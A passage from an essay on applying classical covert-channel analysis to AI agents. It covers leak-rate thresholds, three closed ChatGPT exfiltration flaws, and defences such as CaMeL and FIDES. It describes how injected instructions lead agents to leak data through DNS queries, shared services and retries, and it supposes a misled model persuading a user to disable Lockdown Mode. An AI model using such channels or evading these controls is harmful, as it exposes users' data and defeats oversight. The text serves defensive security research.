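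The Pump sits between the two computers and stores each message in a buffer. It acknowledges the message itself, then passes it on when the high-level computer is ready. The buffer alone does not close the channel, because the high-level program can stop accepting messages until the buffer is full. The Pump then cannot accept a new message until the program removes an old one, so the program again controls the timing of the acknowledgements.

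Kang and Moskowitz calculated the capacity of this channel by counting messages, as Millen did. If the program can respond after a time θ or after 2θ, the capacity is about 0.69/θ. If it can choose any whole multiple of θ, the capacity approaches 1/θ. With θ = 10 ms, that limit would be 100 bits per second.

The Pump therefore also delays its acknowledgements by random amounts. It bases the delays on the high-level computer's recent average response time, so the low-level computer waits about as long on average as it would without the Pump. This obscures the signal and barely slows honest users. Kang and Moskowitz called the design "quasi-secure" because some leakage remains.

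Under the TCSEC, developers could use an engineering estimate of a channel's original rate, but after slowing the channel, they had to test how well their measures worked and document the tests.

### Recording the use of a channel

Auditing leaves a channel open but is meant to deter people from using it. This works only if users cannot evade the auditing and the records identify the sender and receiver without implicating innocent users. The TCSEC required systems to be able to audit storage channels but did not require anyone to turn the auditing on, which weakened the deterrent.

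Work on Secure Xenix showed that such records are hard to interpret. The same operation may alter a variable in one situation and view it in another, and it may affect several channels at once. Ordinary audit records listed the program, the operation and the result, but not the variable, so an auditor often could not tell a sender from a receiver, or a leak from normal work. Two programs could also spread a message across several channels so that each channel seemed to carry only noise. Shieh and Gligor proposed solutions in 1990, including extra fields in the records.

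Audit records can help administrators estimate how much data has leaked, but even good records usually cannot show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. The National Computer Security Center considered auditing impractical for some hardware timing channels.

### The 100 and 1 bit-per-second guideline

The TCSEC's advice on acceptable rates is in a short section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It contains three thresholds:

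- **Above 100 bits per second**, a channel's rate is high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device displayed it.
- **Below 1 bit per second**, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Systems with several security levels had many slow channels built deeply into their designs, and removing them could be very expensive.
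- **Above 1 bit in 10 seconds**, the system should be able to audit the channel wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond to it.

Channels between 1 and 100 bits per second could remain if removing them would make the system too slow. All three figures were guidance rather than requirements.

The 100-bit threshold compares a leak with the speed of a device, which has little to do with the harm the leak could cause. The 1-bit threshold mainly reflects the cost of doing better. How much protection either provides depends on the size of the secret:

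| Rate | 128-bit encryption key | Document of one million characters (8 million bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | 128 seconds | 93 days |
| 0.1 bits per second | 21 minutes | 2.5 years |

A channel at the "acceptable" limit could be too slow to be a practical way to steal a large archive, but it would leak the key in just over two minutes. A channel below the audit threshold could leak the key in less than half an hour, and the system would not need to be able to record it.

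The National Computer Security Center acknowledged in 1993 that no specific policy justified the figures and recommended choosing limits for each setting. It gave the example of a system with up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak fewer than 20 images an hour, or less than 0.2% of the collection. The Center considered this threat negligible because auditors would probably notice a leak that lasted so long.

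Its other example is a system that generates 64-bit keys, each valid for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in less than 11 minutes, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The acceptable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

The satellite example assumes that a spy wants a large part of the collection. A program that could recognise the most important image would need only three and a half minutes to leak it. The Center warned that information about where the images came from might be more sensitive and need separate protection.

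Other factors could also affect the limit. A fast leak matters less if everyone who could receive the data already has a high clearance, or if the channel is hard to use in practice. The Center estimated that processor timing channels could reach 5 to 300 bits per second. It still thought spies were less likely to use them than the much slower directory channel, because other programs add noise and the sender has little control over scheduling.

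### Why capacity can misjudge a short message

Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone cannot show whether a system is safe, because it describes what happens over a very long time. They illustrated this with a noiseless channel that gets slower with use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

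n / (2ⁿ − 1)

This approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel can send a four-bit message in 15 ticks without errors. A channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which would define the leakage a system may allow by the length of the message, the time it takes to send, and how accurately it arrives. For example, a system's owner might decide that no ten-bit message may get out within a week with more than a certain accuracy. They did not propose standard values, and expected the criterion to become stricter as the data became more sensitive.

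They also objected to calling capacity "bandwidth", because bandwidth in the engineering sense is only one of the things that determine capacity. Shannon showed that a channel with bandwidth W, signal power P and random noise power N has a capacity of W log₂(1 + P/N).

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a similar objection. It distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that would be compromised only by a continuous leak that is fast enough. A long-run leakage rate is a suitable measure for the second kind. For a system that protects a key or the answer to one question, it is more useful to measure the total amount that can leak before the secret loses its value.

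### Whether to tolerate slow channels at all

Proctor and Neumann (1992) argued in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that most organisations that need several security levels should have no covert channels between those levels, not even slow ones, because slowing a leak only postpones the harm.

They gave the example of a channel that sends one bit about every thousand seconds and gets it right 75% of the time. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question waits about 17 minutes for the first signal. If the sender repeats the answer, the spy can be 99% sure of it after about five hours. Even if noise reduced a channel to a millionth of a useful bit per second, the answer would arrive in less than twelve days.

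Proctor and Neumann also criticised developers' reasons for leaving timing channels open. Developers often did so because removing the channels would have made the system impractical, but a channel that is hard to remove can still be easy to exploit. Proctor and Neumann worried that developers would use the standards as an excuse for unnecessary flaws.

Proctor and Neumann accepted covert channels in some cases. The channels add no risk if every user has clearance for all the data. Most are also harmless if experts have checked every program for Trojan horses and nobody can create new ones, though few organisations could afford this. A slow channel may be tolerable if the data stops being secret before it can leak, as some battlefield information does. If an organisation can put a price on its data, it can compare the likely loss with the cost of closing the channel, but Proctor and Neumann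 thought it foolish to put a price on national security secrets.

One proposal was for each processor to handle only one security level at a time, with special disk drives and network devices connecting the processors into a larger system. Its proponents accepted that this would waste some capacity, but believed the system could be practical and free of covert channels.

The main argument against closing every channel is that it sacrifices too much reliability and speed. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a payroll system in which a low-level program asks a high-level one to calculate an employee's pay, then resets the record of hours worked. The low-level program should wait for confirmation that the high-level one has read the hours, but the timing of that confirmation can leak information. Without confirmation, the low-level program may reset the record even though its request never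 arrived. The system can keep old versions of the record, but it eventually has to delete them to save space, perhaps before the high-level program has read the right one. Moskowitz and Kang conclude that designers can never completely remove covert channels from practical high-security systems.

This problem remains even when each level has its own computer, because a low-level computer still needs confirmation that its messages have arrived. The Pump's designers noted that the problem arises whether the two programs run on one machine or on two. Separating the processors could still remove many other channels, including the one through the shared VAX bus.

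Both positions are reasonable, but for different kinds of secret. The cost argument is convincing for large collections in which no single item matters much, or for data that soon loses its value. But even a very slow channel can leak a key or a one-word answer that stays valuable for years, and that leak is no less harmful because the channel is expensive to close.

### What remains in current standards

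The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still includes covert channels in its catalogue of security measures, Special Publication 800-53. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the current text. An organisation that adopts this measure has to look for parts of its system that could provide storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. It can also choose to

- test some of the channels to find out which ones people could exploit;
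- reduce the maximum bandwidth to a value that it sets itself; and
- measure the bandwidth of some channels while the system is in normal use.

NIST gives no equivalent of the 100 and 1 bit-per-second thresholds. This is consistent with the 1993 advice to choose limits for each setting, but an organisation could choose a lax limit, and there would be no NIST figure to compare it with.

The measure is also optional for most systems. NIST publishes baselines, which are standard sets of measures for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. SC-31 is not in any of them, so an organisation can meet even the high baseline without looking for covert channels. NIST considers the analysis worthwhile where information could cross between security domains without permission, such as in systems with several security levels and those that hold export-controlled information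 and connect to outside networks. It says developers are best placed to identify where channels might arise.

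## Which steps of the method carry over to agents

Analysts of trusted operating systems stated the policy, listed what programs could change and observe, searched the list for channels, estimated each channel's rate, and decided how to respond, in that order. An agent's vendor could follow most of these steps today. Outsiders have much less information, and the usual way of measuring a leak works poorly for agents.

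### Whether lockdown rules count as a mandatory policy

The National Computer Security Center considered covert channels irrelevant to discretionary policies, because a Trojan horse under such a policy can send the data in an ordinary request. Their relevance to an agent depends on whether the model can use its user's power to relax the rules.

On a personal account, the user can turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat from a label beside the message box or from the chat's menu. OpenAI describes both as user controls, and nothing it has published suggests that the model can operate them. If it can't, the rules bind the model for as long as the chat stays locked, so it makes sense to search that chat for covert channels. Lockdown Mode is still not a mandatory policy in the strict sense, because the user can relax it. A misled model could give the user a plausible reason to turn it off, and some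 users would agree.

An app permission that an administrator grants meets the strict test in one respect, because neither the employee nor the model can widen it. But it controls only which actions the model may take, not who may receive which data. If the model may read a mailbox and post messages where outsiders can see them, it can copy the mail into a post and, like the Trojan horse, needs no covert channel.

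The policy also determines which paths count as leaks. For example, ChatGPT's memory violates a policy that nothing from a locked chat may reach an unlocked one. If the policy only forbids outsiders from receiving the data, memory is allowed, but it becomes dangerous when a later chat can send data out. OpenAI lists the features that Lockdown Mode changes but publishes no rule about who may receive what, so an analyst has to write one first.

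A policy can also restrict what comes in. The Center's example is a program that prints a company's cheques and contains a Trojan horse. Someone with no authority over payments could use a covert channel to tell the Trojan horse whom to pay. The compromised program is then the receiver, and the harm is a false payment rather than a lost secret. Prompt injection violates the same kind of rule, although it usually arrives openly in a document. Lockdown Mode restricts only what goes out.

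### Listing what the model can change and others can see

The Center wanted the inventory of variables and operations to include the processor's instructions and registers, because programs can signal through hardware too. For a chat product, the list would include the sandbox, the services the sandbox uses, the software that displays answers, stored memories and every connected app. OpenAI could draw up the list from its own code, but outsiders have to start from help pages.

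Those pages describe features rather than the variables needed to build a matrix. The Lockdown Mode page, for example, does not mention the page preview, the package service or the sandbox's name lookups, the routes behind Check Point's three main findings. Even a matrix built from the Xenix reference manuals, which were written for programmers, had large gaps.

Chat products also change quickly. In early December 2026, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode page had last been updated four days earlier. A search as slow as the one done on Secure Xenix would be out of date before analysts finished it. A vendor can also replace an internal service without changing its public documentation. Outsiders can still use their list of shared resources to decide what to test, but they cannot show that the list is complete.

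The step works better when designers publish how their system works. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, includes an analysis of its own covert channels. The design assumes unlimited storage, but a real system would have a quota, and an error message about the quota could reveal how much material an attacker had caused the agent to store. This resembles the disk quota channel that Millen learned of at MITRE decades earlier. To close the channel, *PerMIT* requires that no operation behave differently according to the total amount stored, but this requirement does not cover delays that an outside party could measure.

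Other designers also draw on the older methods. Metere cites Kemmerer's matrix. *AgenticOS* proposes building each agent's interface from a declared list of needs, so an agent with no declared network access could not request a name lookup. Starting from an empty interface makes the inventory much easier, though the designer still has to work out what each permitted operation affects.

### Three closed flaws in the terms of a matrix

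The three ChatGPT flaws can each be described by who altered something, what they altered and who could view it.

| Flaw | Alterer | Shared attribute | Viewer | Could a matrix have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | Code in the victim's container | A property attached to a stored package | Code in the attacker's container | Yes, if the analyst listed the properties |
| Name lookups (DNS) | Code in the sandbox | The name in a query that the resolver passed on | The owner of an outside domain | Yes, if the analyst followed queries beyond the resolver |
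| HTML preview | A page running in the preview | A request from a window outside the sandbox | The owner of an outside server | Probably not from the design; code review or testing could have |

The package service fits the method best. Its properties would have had both an M and an R in the matrix, and the analyst could have seen that this combination was suspicious without imagining an attack.

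The DNS flaw is a slightly harder case. An analyst who stopped at the edge of the sandbox would have found a program that could contact only an approved resolver. To find the leak, the analyst must also consider what the resolver does with a query. Kemmerer's procedure for indirect reads covers this step if the table includes both the program's query and the resolver's handling of it, but the table must also list the outside domain owner as a possible viewer.

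The preview flaw was mainly an ordinary implementation error. OpenAI had already decided that a page should not open a new window without the user's approval, so a matrix based on that decision would have listed the path as controlled. The actual permissions let the page open a window anyway, and only someone who examined or tested them would have noticed. A matrix built from the code might have caught the flaw, but so might an ordinary security review.

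In hindsight, all three rows look easier to fill in than they were, because Check Point's researchers had already found the attributes that OpenAI's designers overlooked. The matrix could have exposed two of the flaws if someone inside OpenAI had filled it in thoroughly.

The method is less useful inside the model. Everything in the conversation can affect every word the model writes, so a matrix of the model's inputs and outputs would have a mark in nearly every cell. Analysts can avoid this by treating the whole model as one untrusted sender and examining only the software around it.

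### Counting leaks by the message

The classical rate calculation assumes that the sender and receiver run continuously and that each bit takes a certain amount of time to send. But an agent often acts only when its user gives it a task, so the number of messages may limit a leak more than elapsed time does.

Suppose an agent can send an outsider one of eight fixed replies per task, and its user gives it ten tasks a day. The choice of reply can carry at most three bits, so the agent can leak up to 30 bits a day, or about 0.00035 bits per second. This is far below the rate at which the TCSEC recommended auditing, and below the 0.002 bits per second that the Center suggested for a system generating short-lived keys. But a single reply could reveal whether a medical record contains a particular diagnosis, and 43 replies could carry a 128-bit encryption key. Using the agent only every second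 day would halve the average rate without reducing how much each reply could reveal.

An agent that works unattended is closer to the classical case because it may make hundreds of requests in a few minutes. An analyst therefore needs to know the most that one message can carry and how many messages the agent can send before the secret loses its value.

The model's ability to summarise matters more than either figure, and it made the narrow DNS channel dangerous. A 1980s Trojan horse could search for a file and copy it, but it usually could not work out which sentence mattered. Moskowitz and Kang's objection that capacity is an inadequate measure for short messages therefore applies more strongly to agents.

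Agents also add a new kind of noise, because a model may refuse the hidden instructions or misunderstand them, as the small model in *Silent Egress* probably did. Classical analysts ignored noise that hindered a channel when they calculated its maximum capacity, and the same caution makes sense here. A more capable model may resist more injections, but it may also carry out a complicated one more accurately if it is misled.

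### Removing, slowing and recording

Removing a channel works as well for agents as it did for operating systems. OpenAI took away the preview's permission to open pop-ups and decommissioned the package service, and both changes work no matter how an attacker words a prompt. So does cached browsing, which removes a class of requests.

Delays are less useful. Making an agent wait ten seconds before each reply would annoy its user but barely hinder an attacker who needs only one reply. Limiting the number of outgoing messages, or the choices within each one, addresses the risk more directly.

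Auditing carries over to agents only in part. OpenAI lets eligible Enterprise and Edu administrators review records of supported app activity, and Lockdown Mode does not by itself change which records are available. These records could show that an agent posted a comment, but they are much less likely to show a signal sent through an internal service that customers cannot see. The vendor would therefore have to keep and examine records of those signals.

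OpenAI's help page also gives no maximum rate for any remaining channel. It ranks app actions by risk, but doesn't estimate how much leakage to expect from those that remain available. Publishing a rate per second might mislead customers, because it describes an agent's leaks poorly, but a limit on the number and variety of outgoing messages would be meaningful.

### How CaMeL attaches labels to data

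An app permission allows or forbids a whole action, whatever data the model puts in it. Information-flow control is more precise because it checks the labels on the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that these labels commonly cover confidentiality, which is about who may read the data, and integrity, which is about whether it came from a trusted source.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, applied this idea to agents in a system called CaMeL. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model plans the work and can call tools without ever seeing that text.

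Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a weakness in his original design. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Bob, whose address is in a document. An instruction hidden in the document cannot change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the agent emails the attacker instead of Bob.

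CaMeL handles a similar request, to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. It records where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter gives the address the email's labels, because one came from the other.
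4. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the address. If it isn't one the user already trusts, the agent can ask for approval.

In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the policies are ordinary Python functions. Each one receives the requested tool call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Neither language model makes this decision.

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines as confining the agent to a plan that only trusted information has shaped. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it cannot add a new one. CaMeL's policies limit which data each tool may receive. Someone has to write and maintain those policies, and Willison worries that users who must approve many actions will begin to approve everything.

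### How labels spread in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system in which software tracks the labels. The model can choose each step after seeing the result of the last, as most agents do, and doesn't have to write the whole plan in advance.

When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. If people A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

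{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Data combined from two sources is untrusted if either source is. The same rule applies to everything the model writes, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input influenced a particular answer. One untrusted email in the conversation therefore makes all later output untrusted.

This would soon stop an agent from doing anything important, so FIDES keeps such data out of the conversation. It stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the email. If the next step depends on what the email says, a separate model without tools can read it and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

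FIDES can also record an answer's format in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, an answer from a short list of *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject a sentence, because one bit leaves an attacker little room to give instructions. The log₂ *k* limit comes from covert channel analysis and is applied here inside the agent. It covers only one answer, so a designer also has to count how many answers the agent requests.

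Before a tool call, FIDES can enforce two rules. An important action must be based on trusted information, and every recipient of the data must be allowed to read it. The second rule limits the harm even when a misled model chooses the action.

### What FIDES guarantees and leaves out

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. For any sequence of steps the agent might perform, let *g* be their combined effect on stored data. If two starting states, d₁ and d₂, look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also look the same. The agent therefore cannot copy a secret into something the outsider can see.

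The definition holds the sequence of steps fixed, so it doesn't rule out implicit flows. In an implicit flow, a secret affects which tools the agent calls, or in what order, and an outsider who sees the calls may learn something about the secret. Noninterference would rule out these leaks, but Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive. In practice, it would forbid nearly any tool call with a public effect once the agent had read confidential data. They also leave out timing and the length of network packets.

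CaMeL goes somewhat further. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), the original CaMeL paper discusses leaks through requests that depend on a secret, through errors that change what the agent does next, and through timing. A strict mode addresses the examples of the first two by tracking the influence of conditions as well as copied data. The timing example needs a clock, which the interpreter does not give programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) still recommends further protection against signals in how many times an action repeats and how long the work takes.

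These remaining channels resemble the ones Lampson described. Labels are attached to data, so they cannot track a signal that an agent sends by withholding or delaying a request.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the standard set of tasks with injected instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

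| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

With no rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With the rules on, no genuine attack succeeded against any version, so the extra mechanisms in FIDES improved usefulness rather than security. They recovered only part of the usefulness lost to the rules. In the travel tasks they reduced usefulness, because the rules rarely interfered there and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

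Some of the loss is unavoidable. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent if the file is untrusted. Even a better model cannot complete such a task without breaking the policy or asking someone to relax it.

Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. A later test suggests that this rate depends heavily on whether CaMeL's policies are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with the newer GPT-5.2 on 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. They also cite similar results for TypeGuard, which checks an agent's programs by their data types. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

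### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One arises when a secret determines whether the program changes a variable. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program changes it, but not if the program skips the change. The unchanged value still reveals which way the decision went, but its label wrongly lets anyone see it. Syntactic flow analysis, the mechanical method from the operating system era, would have recorded a flow in both cases.

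The other gap is in the software around the interpreter. If a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can ask the privileged model for another attempt. The policy's decision to block the first attempt may depend on a secret, in which case the decision reveals one bit. Most security proofs allow one such bit per run, but repeated retries could leak the whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk but offers no formal guarantee.

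To avoid such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation passes labels on. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in it and checked the proof with the software Lean. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they stated the theorem in terms of probabilities. Changing a secret does not change how likely an outsider is to see each result, except that the secret may affect whether the program finishes.

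They then built an agent in this language and ran it on the same banking tasks. With its rules on, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. The difference is large, though the samples are small. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

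Those two attacks succeeded because the language lets a program declare that it will trust a particular untrusted value. A reviewer can find this exception in the code, but no label could have distinguished the false bill from a genuine one. Without the exception, the agent blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks (30 instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another).

Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan before the agent runs it, much as analysts once searched a design before programmers built it. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of possible states, and a program called a model checker looks for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model can repair the plan. This catches some problems early, but the software may reject a safe plan because it simplifies loops, a difficulty the older method shared.

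Combining protected agents creates another problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one that read a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and a coordinator that gave the other two their tasks. A hidden instruction in the database couldn't change the database agent's plan. But the coordinator copied text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

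Their solution sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached as data moves between agents. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and never with the new version. Results varied widely between models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still defeat the new version.

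On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL's protection reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The new version reduced those two models' rate by less than one further point. But the researchers had switched off policies about data, so the figures exclude the loss Garby and colleagues measured. Most of the drop in completion rate came from agents that had to settle their plans before seeing the data.

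Other researchers are trying to track influence through the model more precisely. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) mentions NeuroTaint, which tracks untrusted data across language models and ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether such data influenced the details of a sensitive tool call. More precise tracking could let agents do more legitimate work, but a guarantee would then depend on measuring the model's behaviour correctly.

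### The case for using the old methods

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that agent security is a branch of computer security and should use its methods. Models will remain unreliable, so designers should protect the system around them, as they have long done with other unreliable parts. The paper recommends separating instructions from data, granting each agent only the access it needs, and controlling information flow. It predicts that these measures will stop a large share of attacks once researchers solve several open problems.

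Evidence from the past two years supports this. Two of the three fixed ChatGPT flaws fit a table that Kemmerer described in 1983. The kind of error CaMeL made in its treatment of skipped steps was a textbook example long before language models existed. In FIDES's tests, fixed rules stopped every genuine attack, although the underlying model was easy to fool.

A guarantee based on tracking data holds only where the data is tracked, and agents have many places where tracking stops. CaMeL's retries happened outside its interpreter, and its labels were lost when data passed from one agent to another. A tracker inside ChatGPT would have missed the package service unless OpenAI had extended the labels to it. Tracking in operating systems also had limits, but their designers could describe the whole machine. That is harder for a chat product, which depends on browsers, outside apps and services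 from several companies, and may change from month to month.

### The case against

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* raises a deeper objection to classical analysis, which limits how much information can leak and assumes that this also limits the harm. Agents that can plan and coordinate may use a tiny capacity to leak the one fact that matters most, such as whether a company will accept an offer. In that case, we can infer little about the worst outcome from a limit on leaked bits. The note adds that nobody can fully specify how learned agents will behave, and that an observer generally cannot predict which signals they will use. Peters-Gill and colleagues share the concern and doubt that listing channels and reducing their capacity will be enough.

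The best reply is that analysts can find and remove a channel without predicting how the sender will behave. Classical analysts assumed a hostile program with the best possible code. Once OpenAI had shut down the shared package service, a model's skill at using it no longer mattered. The objection is much stronger against the later decision to tolerate a slow channel. Vendors will often face that decision, because an agent that isn't allowed to send anything to anyone is of little use. When they do, a low rate alone is a poor reason to leave a channel open.
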